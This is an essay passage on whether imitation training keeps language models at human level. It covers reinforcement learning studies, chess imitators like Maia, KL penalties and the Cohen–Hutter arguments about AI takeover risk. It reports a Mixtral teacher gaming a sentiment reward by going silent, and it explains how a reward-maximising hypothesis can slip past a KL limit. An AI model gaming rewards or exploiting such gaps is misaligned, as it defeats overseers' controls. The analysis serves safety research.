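So human games aren't necessary for superhuman Go. They may even have made Master slightly weaker, although Master also relied on board features that people had designed by hand. But Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, because even when two programs play at random, one of them wins and can be rewarded. A language model that began with random tokens would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Imitation gets it to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

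### What a reward can strengthen

In mathematics and programming, developers mostly use verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. A common method called GRPO then compares the attempts with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

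$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. (The full version adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

Suppose one attempt out of eight is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. That restriction is less serious if the base model can do many things that it usually doesn't.

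### Ability that a base model doesn't show

Chris van Merwijk has speculated that a model trained to imitate many people becomes a superhuman reasoner with a table of constraints. The reasoner has the abilities of all the people it imitates, and the constraints determine which abilities appear in each context. Such a model could subtract correctly but would still make the usual mistakes when continuing a confused child's homework. If van Merwijk is right, a little further training might remove the constraints in a particular field, and an unusual enough prompt might avoid them.

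In *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?*, van Merwijk and Joar Skalse list some rival guesses about what such a model learns, which they had thought about for less than an hour. The model might contain many separate simulations of people and run whichever one fits the prompt. Further training could then do little more than turn it into a slightly different person. Or it might have a single, very broad model of the world and work out what each writer knows. Reinforcement learning could then, in effect, get it to write as someone who knows everything and plans well.

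Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks some version of the hidden-ability hypothesis has to be true, at least for facts and programming. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia than any person has and can write code in more programming languages. One prompt may bring out only what one writer would know, but different prompts bring out different parts of the model's knowledge. To deny that this combined knowledge is usable, one would have to claim that no prompt or further training could ever bring out more than a single person would know.

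Van Merwijk replied that the denial can be more modest. Perhaps no single prompt could bring out everything, but a set of prompts could. For example, some knowledge might appear only if the prompt sounds as if an American gun-rights activist wrote it.

This makes little difference for separate questions, because a user can ask each one in a different way. It matters when one problem needs knowledge from several kinds of writer at once. In the two-hop experiment, a small case of this, the model usually failed unless it wrote down the intermediate step. Reinforcement learning might help simply by training the model to write such steps down routinely.

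People may be unable to express some of the hidden knowledge either. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that people make many judgements they can't explain. A model that predicts those judgements accurately must contain the knowledge behind them in some form, and developers might be able to use it in ways that those people can't. The essay found little evidence at the time that this had made any model superhuman.

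### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers look for hidden ability by letting a model try repeatedly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. For a whole test, researchers average these scores over the problems.

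Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

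A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but unable to solve the second, an effect researchers call sharpening.

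Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. On a hard competition test, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. They also tried six reinforcement learning methods, and with each one, the trained model's success rate in one attempt (pass@1) was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate in 256 attempts (pass@256). If they are right, base models can solve many problems that current training hasn't made them solve reliably.

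That ability is hard to use without a way to recognise the right attempt. Lowering the sampling temperature won't help if a wrong answer is more common. A program that checks proofs or runs code can identify the right attempt, but most questions have no such checker.

### Lucky answers

Some right answers are luck. Answers on the AIME, an American school math competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

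*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By this measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the base model rarely got right. The model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 school problems and to five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing almost never passes all the tests. But six problems is a very small sample, and Wen and colleagues could check far more solutions because they used another AI model as the judge. That judge had only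 eight billion parameters and could make mistakes.

### Results from 2026

Later studies haven't settled on one pattern. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives results for a larger one. Cai and colleagues tested five models, with and without some help from a teacher:

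| Study | Training | Change in problems solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | Ordinary reinforcement learning, 1 billion parameters | up 2.4 points (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Ordinary reinforcement learning, 14 billion parameters | down 3.4 points (64 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues | Ordinary reinforcement learning, average of five models | down 0.5 points (256 attempts) |
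| Cai and colleagues | The same models with a teacher's worked solutions | up 9.8 points (256 attempts) |

Bangera and Gupta interpret their result as sharpening, because the base model could already solve 94.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. That is reasonable for most of the problems, but coverage also went up, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it went down.

A small overall change in how many problems a model can solve can hide larger gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. So these models learned to solve new problems, but forgot slightly more old ones.

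The last row of the table involves some imitation. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues looked for problems that the model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then returned to reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model could solve more problems after imitating the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Here imitation widened a model's abilities where reinforcement learning alone hadn't, because the model had better solutions to imitate.

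Sharpening may also depend on how a model is trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pre-training. After only four billion tokens of imitation, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose too. Pass@32 fell only when they first trained the model on worked solutions. They suspect that this intermediate step, which most developers include, narrows a model's range.

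It can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues skipped that step in their mathematics experiments and still saw base models overtake trained ones. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and some of the crossovers came later.

### Skills the base model seems to lack

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing abilities comes from puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used new puzzles of this type, written in a programming notation invented for the study, so no model could have read the solutions. A four-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved essentially all of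 them.

Rewarding only complete solutions failed at first because there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but this soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply.

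Failing 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the model had no chance of success. With a success rate of one in 10,000, it would fail them all 28% of the time. The 450 training steps involved about 350,000 attempts, so the model had far more chances to find a solution during training than in the original test. Still, calling an ability hidden isn't very informative if it appears too rarely for anyone to have used it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that later training can never elicit a capability the model didn't acquire during imitation. That claim is consistent with these puzzle results only if almost any combination of simpler skills counts as already acquired.

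Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately, and then learned through reinforcement learning to compute $f(g(x))$, a combination they had never seen. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning brought no improvement on chained problems unless the model had first studied some two-part examples. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

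Qu's tests suggest why the results differ. Models that had mastered each step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start improving. This is the same problem as the eight wrong attempts, and small differences in the set-up can decide whether a model ever gets its first success.

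*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the wider disagreement. It finds that training on hard problems does expand what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. The gains are visible on strange puzzles because the base model has little to forget there. In mathematics, where the base model is already good, the losses can cancel out the gains.

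Even in the optimistic studies, the gains from reinforcement learning depend heavily on imitation. Bansal and colleagues found that adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the imitation stage made reinforcement learning much more effective, while making the model four times larger did not. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on error-free solutions and so never learned to correct mistakes. Teaching it to do so afterwards took about as much training as the original imitation.

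For ordinary mathematics and programming, the small models in these studies seem to get most of their skills from imitation and much of their reliability from reinforcement learning. The balance could be different in the leading developers' models, which are far larger. None of these studies measured whether the base models outperformed the people they had learned from.

### Learning from experience

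David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, expects language models to improve beyond imitation through reinforcement learning, as Go programs did. He and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

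Silver and Sutton also warn that rewards based on human judgment can reintroduce a human limit. When people score an AI's answers, as in preference alignment, the AI can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. For example, a chess program scored by a coach on how good each move looked would learn to avoid sacrifices the coach didn't understand. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured results instead, such as a cake's rating from someone who has eaten it rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

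They don't treat imitation as a mistake, though, because they credit human data with giving AI its breadth. Reinforcement learning had already produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but those programs could do nothing outside their games.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation leaves out something more basic, which is how people learn. In his view, a language model can imitate Joe before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not how Joe changes during that month. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory, along with the usual misunderstandings, but still couldn't invent a new field.

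Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in roughly that situation got from the Stone Age to modern science, but he doesn't think the models would. With fixed parameters, they would have to keep whole new sciences in the text they were processing, and models cope badly with large bodies of connected ideas that are nothing like their training data. They could instead keep updating their parameters, but that would require a way to choose which new ideas to learn. If the models' own judgments were the only guide, their errors would build up. Byrnes concludes that they would need some test of success, and that over time this test would shape them more than imitation had.

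One commenter objects that this describes bad imitators. People invented writing and science, so a perfect imitator of people would too, and might need only good notes to make up for a poor memory. Byrnes responds by imagining a long line of capable adults from a century before anyone had invented linear algebra. Each gets one hour to work on it and can leave notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent it, because it takes much longer than an hour to learn the existing ideas well enough to add to them.

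The commenter is right that perfect imitation could take a model beyond today's knowledge, because a model that learned exactly as people do could keep learning, as people will. But a corpus contains mostly what people wrote before and after they learned something, and very little about what changed in their heads in between. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect imitation to fall short of people at this kind of learning, even if it exceeds them in other ways. Recent AI mathematics is only a partial test of the argument, because those models answered questions in fields that people had already built, while the models in the box would have to build one field on top of another with nobody outside to correct them.

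## Attempts to restore a human-level limit

If imitation training doesn't keep an AI at human level by itself, developers could try to build the limit in. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, some for safety and others to create a realistic chess opponent or a better model of how people read.

### Copying one person

A model of many authors can pool their knowledge and average out their mistakes, so an obvious way to restore a human-level limit is to imitate only one person. Paul Christiano calls such a system a copycat in *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital. It predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. To define what the user would do in the AI's place, he imagines the user operating it by remote control. A simpler AI could help the user produce the training examples if people are bad at part of the job, such as moving a robot's arm. A copycat is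 appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano objects that machines usually can't match a person exactly, and it is then unclear what they should aim for. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by two measures the best imitation is a robot that always knocks the pile over. If the robot fails with probability $f$, it does the same thing as the person with probability $0.05f$, which is highest when it always fails. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does, and only $-\ln 0.05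 \approx 3.0$ if the robot always fails.

Language models are better placed to imitate people than the robot is, because they can output any text. But a model that can't find a mathematician's proofs may still learn what they look like. Its closest imitation could be a confidently written proof with a wrong step, which the mathematician would never have published. Christiano concludes that a real copycat comes with no guarantee. He thinks it is sensible to return to maximising something, such as a person's rating of how well the AI reproduced the intended behaviour, although that can bring back the problems he hoped to avoid.

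One person also produces too little data. Someone who wrote 1,000 words every day for 50 years would leave about 18 million words, and the main corpus of Olmo 3 has about 240,000 times as many. The problem is similar in chess, even though keen players leave thousands of complete games. *Matilda* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to tune Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate people, to individual players. With at least 5,000 games by a player, tuning improved predictions of that player's moves by four to five percentage points. With about 1,000 games, tuning didn't work, and the untuned network often predicted the player's moves better.

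*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer method, Maia4All, which needs only a small number of games because it starts from prototype players. Both methods copy one person by slightly adjusting a network that has learned from many others. A copy of one writer would probably also have to start from a model of the whole corpus, so it would still contain what that model had learned from everyone else.

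Even a perfect copy of a person would be limited to human level only in what it could do on each occasion, not in how much work it could do in total. Suppose a chemist works 2,000 hours a year, and a copy of her works ten times as fast, day and night. In one year, the copy would do 87,600 hours of work, or almost 44 years of hers. A thousand copies would do nearly 44,000 years of her work. Genewein and colleagues' level for humanity as a whole, 20,000 experts working for ten years, amounts to 200,000 years of work. A thousand copies would match that in under five years, and ten thousand copies in under six months.

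The copies would be less useful than 20,000 different experts because they would all have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the chemist knew no surgery, none of the copies would either. But they could divide a long search for a new catalyst among themselves and finish it in weeks. It's also hard to say what the chemist "wouldn't do" in this position, since nobody has ever been one of many copies of themselves.

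### Asking for a given level

Another approach is to train on many people but ask the model to perform like a particular kind of person. The Maia project has tried this in chess since 2020. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes training a network like AlphaZero's to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Maia's developers left out AlphaZero's search through possible continuations because it made the predictions worse. They trained nine models, each on players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900.

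*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* notes that each Maia model plays above the level of the players whose games it was trained on. This is the low-temperature effect again, since Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

The models are also much closer in strength than the ratings in their names. In a puzzle test that a user posted on Lichess, Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435, when a puzzle counted as solved if the model got at least the first move right. The user also found that the ratings of the 1100 and 1900 bots that play on the site were within 200 points of each other, although the players they were trained on were 800 points apart. Averaging probably helps the lowest model most, as it did with the ChessFormers.

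Drawing moves at temperature 1 should avoid this effect. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did this with Allie, a 355-million-parameter model trained on 91 million human games. Allie receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, and the researchers set its own to match its opponent's. They also tested versions that look ahead before moving. In all, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against the various versions and Maia:

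| Program | Strength against players rated about 1100 | Strength against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, looking ahead equally far at every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, looking ahead more where a person would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

At the lower level, 1100, sampling at temperature 1 very nearly limits Allie to the strength of the players it imitates. At the higher level, Allie is much weaker than the players it imitates because it makes blunders that they don't. Always choosing the most probable move raises its strength there from 2136 to 2260. Adding a search raises it much further, even though Allie evaluates positions using only what it learned from human games. The cap at 1100 therefore holds only if nobody changes the settings or adds a search.

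Newer versions of Maia also use one network for all levels. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a network trained on 169 million games, and the version on Maia Chess can aim for any rating from 600 to 2600. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original models. It represents ratings on a continuous scale from 0 to 5000. The strongest people are rated about 3000, so a user could ask for a player better than any human, though the model would have to extrapolate.

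A single network has still learned from strong play when a user asks it for weak play. To study what happens to that knowledge, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at higher ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a piece, from the numbers inside the network. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. So when Maia-2 plays like a beginner and ignores a threat, the network still contains information about that threat.

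The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns these internal numbers into a move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A large gain was easier to achieve on this test because Maia-2 could already solve all these positions at higher settings. They also trained a separate last layer for each feature, and these worked much less well on positions involving other features. Even so, the result fits van Merwijk's picture of a capable model held back by constraints. Such a model may produce human-level work when asked to, but anyone able to retrain it may be able to remove the limit with little retraining.

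The original Maia 1100 is safer in this respect because it was not trained on strong players' games. The equivalent for text would be to leave expert work out of the training data, but that would also remove much of the reason to build the model.

### Limiting data and memory

Oh and Linzen want language models to predict text about as well as people do, so that scientists can use them to study reading. They suggest several ways to make models less superhuman, the first of which is to train them on much less data. They cite the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has encountered. Around 40% of the training text is speech to children or writing for them.

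These models learn the structure of language well. On the tests in the first challenge, in 2023, which mostly covered grammar and language understanding, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. But 100 million words is about a twentieth of the encyclopedia text in Olmo 3's corpus, so a corpus that size can include little medicine, law or programming. Talkie was trained on almost 2,000 times as much text and did only somewhat better than guessing on the harder school science questions. Its text was old, but a corpus of 100 million words would have to leave out far more.

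A 12-year-old has also learned a great deal by seeing and doing things. A model trained on only as many words as the child has encountered would know less than the child about most of the world, so this limit could leave it well below human level. A human-sized corpus limits how many subjects a model can master, but it may still allow superhuman performance in one of them. The version of GPT-2 that beat neuroscientists at recognising real results had trained on about one and a half lifetimes of reading, all of it about neuroscience.

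Oh and Linzen's other proposals concern memory. Developers could edit a trained model to remove facts that most readers don't know, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace. They could change the loss so that a guess close in meaning to the right word, such as the name of another city, earns some credit. To weaken a model's memory of the text it is currently reading, they could make earlier words harder to retrieve, or go back to recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a fixed amount of space. Some experiments along these lines have made models' predictions fit people's reading times better.

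Oh and Linzen say nobody yet knows whether training on the BabyLM corpus fixes the memory problem. Limiting a model's memory for safety would also make it less useful. A model that forgets the start of a contract can't check whether the end contradicts it, and people use chatbots partly because they can work with a whole document at once. Nor would poor memory remove a skill such as chess, where everything the model needs is on the board.

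### Penalising departures from an imitator

Developers can also keep reinforcement learning but make it costly for the model to stray from an imitator. If $q$ is the imitator and $\pi$ is the model in training, they reward the model for

$$\text{reward} - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The sum is the KL divergence of the model from the imitator. If the imitator would do something one time in a million and the model always does it, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$. (The unit is called a nat.) If the imitator would never do it, the divergence is infinite. Many developers have used a penalty like this in training chatbots.

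The penalty wouldn't cap a model at human level even if the imitator were perfect. If one player in twenty would play a winning sacrifice, a model that always plays it incurs a penalty of only $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats. More generally, taking the best of $n$ attempts by the imitator incurs a penalty of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so a limit of 10 nats still lets a model match the best of about 60,000 attempts. The penalty is better suited to stopping a model from doing things that no person would do.

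*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fail at this too, because the imitator only predicts what the person would do. Suppose a bank clerk would never send a customer's records to a stranger, but an imitator trained on too little of her work assigns this a probability of one in a thousand. This error hardly affects how well it predicts her. But a model that always sends the records is infinitely far from the clerk and only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the imitator.

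To see whether better prediction would help, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with many hypotheses about the person and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. The hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight.

For any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until a particular event happens and maximises reward from then on. Before the event, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours one over the other. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program has about a billionth of the weight of the shorter one. When the event happens, a model can start maximising reward for a penalty of roughly 30 bits, or 21 nats. The penalty applies only once, because the imitator updates on the new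 behaviour and assigns more probability to it afterwards.

The KL divergence stays small because both the event and the goal are simple to describe. As the training data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new situations on the road despite enormous training sets. Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse, because the only actions that can then become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

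No real system is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The researchers trained the teacher to get cheerful replies from the student, as scored by a small program that rates the sentiment of a text. They limited how far the teacher could depart from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

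The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, so silence brought a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it to establish silence in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher established silence only some of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model better than the 20-nat teachers 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teachers 85% of the time. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not make silence rarer.

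A budget of 10 nats lets a model adopt behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from people. The experiment is small, with three successful training runs for each budget, and rude silence is far less serious than catastrophe. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising plans are generally simple.

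### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that asks a person when it is unsure. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probability left over is its chance of asking for help. Here is an example with three hypotheses about how an assistant would handle an email:

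| | Send a reply | Save a draft | Delete the account | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

If one of the hypotheses describes the person correctly, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A model within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it can't do anything that the person would never do. The developers choose how implausible a hypothesis must be before the imitator drops it. Keeping more hypotheses makes it more likely that the correct one is among them, but makes the imitator ask more often. An earlier theorem shows that its chance of asking falls towards zero over time.

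Nobody knows how to build this imitator, because comparing all the hypotheses takes far too much computation. Training several networks and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the networks could miss the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer questions.

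Even if this approach worked, it wouldn't restore the human-level cap. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" while ruling out particular actions that the people it imitates never take. Ruling out those actions could be more useful for safety than a cap, since a person of ordinary ability can still do a lot of harm.

### Whether safety needs the cap

Brandes hoped that language models would be safer because they would stay closer to human ability. Cohen and Hutter argue from human behaviour instead. They say that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly. Because training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts this outcome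 needs a very careful argument.

They sometimes describe the target of imitation as "a human" and sometimes as "humans", but the two carry different risks. Suppose one person in 10,000 would seize total control if they could. A faithful imitator of people in general, started afresh a million times, would behave like such a person about 100 times. A user could also get it to imitate a tyrant by asking it to continue the tyrant's diary. Developers could make this danger much smaller by imitating one carefully chosen person, but they would then face the shortage of data and Christiano's problem of inexact copies.

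A stronger reply is that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. Many conquerors went as far as their armies could take them, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with much greater power. An imitator that has the combined knowledge of thousands of specialists, or runs as a million fast copies, is in a situation no human has been in. The argument therefore seems to depend on something like the human-level cap after all.

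Cohen and Hutter could answer that an imitator may have more knowledge than people without acting on it. Just as a model that can subtract still copies a confused child's mistakes, a faithful imitator would act as uninterested in ruling the world as most people are, and would gain power slowly if at all. This answer is fairly convincing for a single imitator doing ordinary work at temperature 1. It is weaker for a million copies working together, because the training data contains no examples of how people behave in that position.

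Most of their paper responds to six arguments that imitators are dangerous. Yudkowsky has argued that a model able to simulate people making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a planner needs a goal and a list of possible actions, and that its plan has no effect until something carries it out. An imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person will do next.

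They also consider an argument, drawn from a story by Gwern Branwen, that a model might treat its own output as the story of an AI that takes over the world, and continue that story. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work, so a model imitating the author wouldn't either. This reply depends on a human-level limit, at least on what the model writes. It fails if someone uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write stories whose plans would work.

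The researcher David Krueger worries that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it the way a person would", so a model might learn it instead. Cohen and Hutter respond that the simpler rule predicts the data badly, because the data is full of people planning like people. A model could still learn to plan like a person in most situations and perfectly in a few special ones, but Cohen and Hutter think this is too complicated to be likely.

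It is also close to the hypothesis that undermines the KL penalty, which is that the person will behave normally until some new event and then maximise reward. With a billionth of the weight, that hypothesis will almost never determine what an imitator does when developers simply sample its outputs. But reinforcement learning can make the behaviour it predicts the model's main behaviour if that leads to more reward. So the two papers are compatible, but the safety argument holds only if developers stop at imitation. Cohen and Hutter say that the risk from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term is in stark contrast to the risk from imitators, and they want regulators to restrict those agents separately. Their reassurance applies to base models, while most people use chatbots and agents that have also had reinforcement learning.
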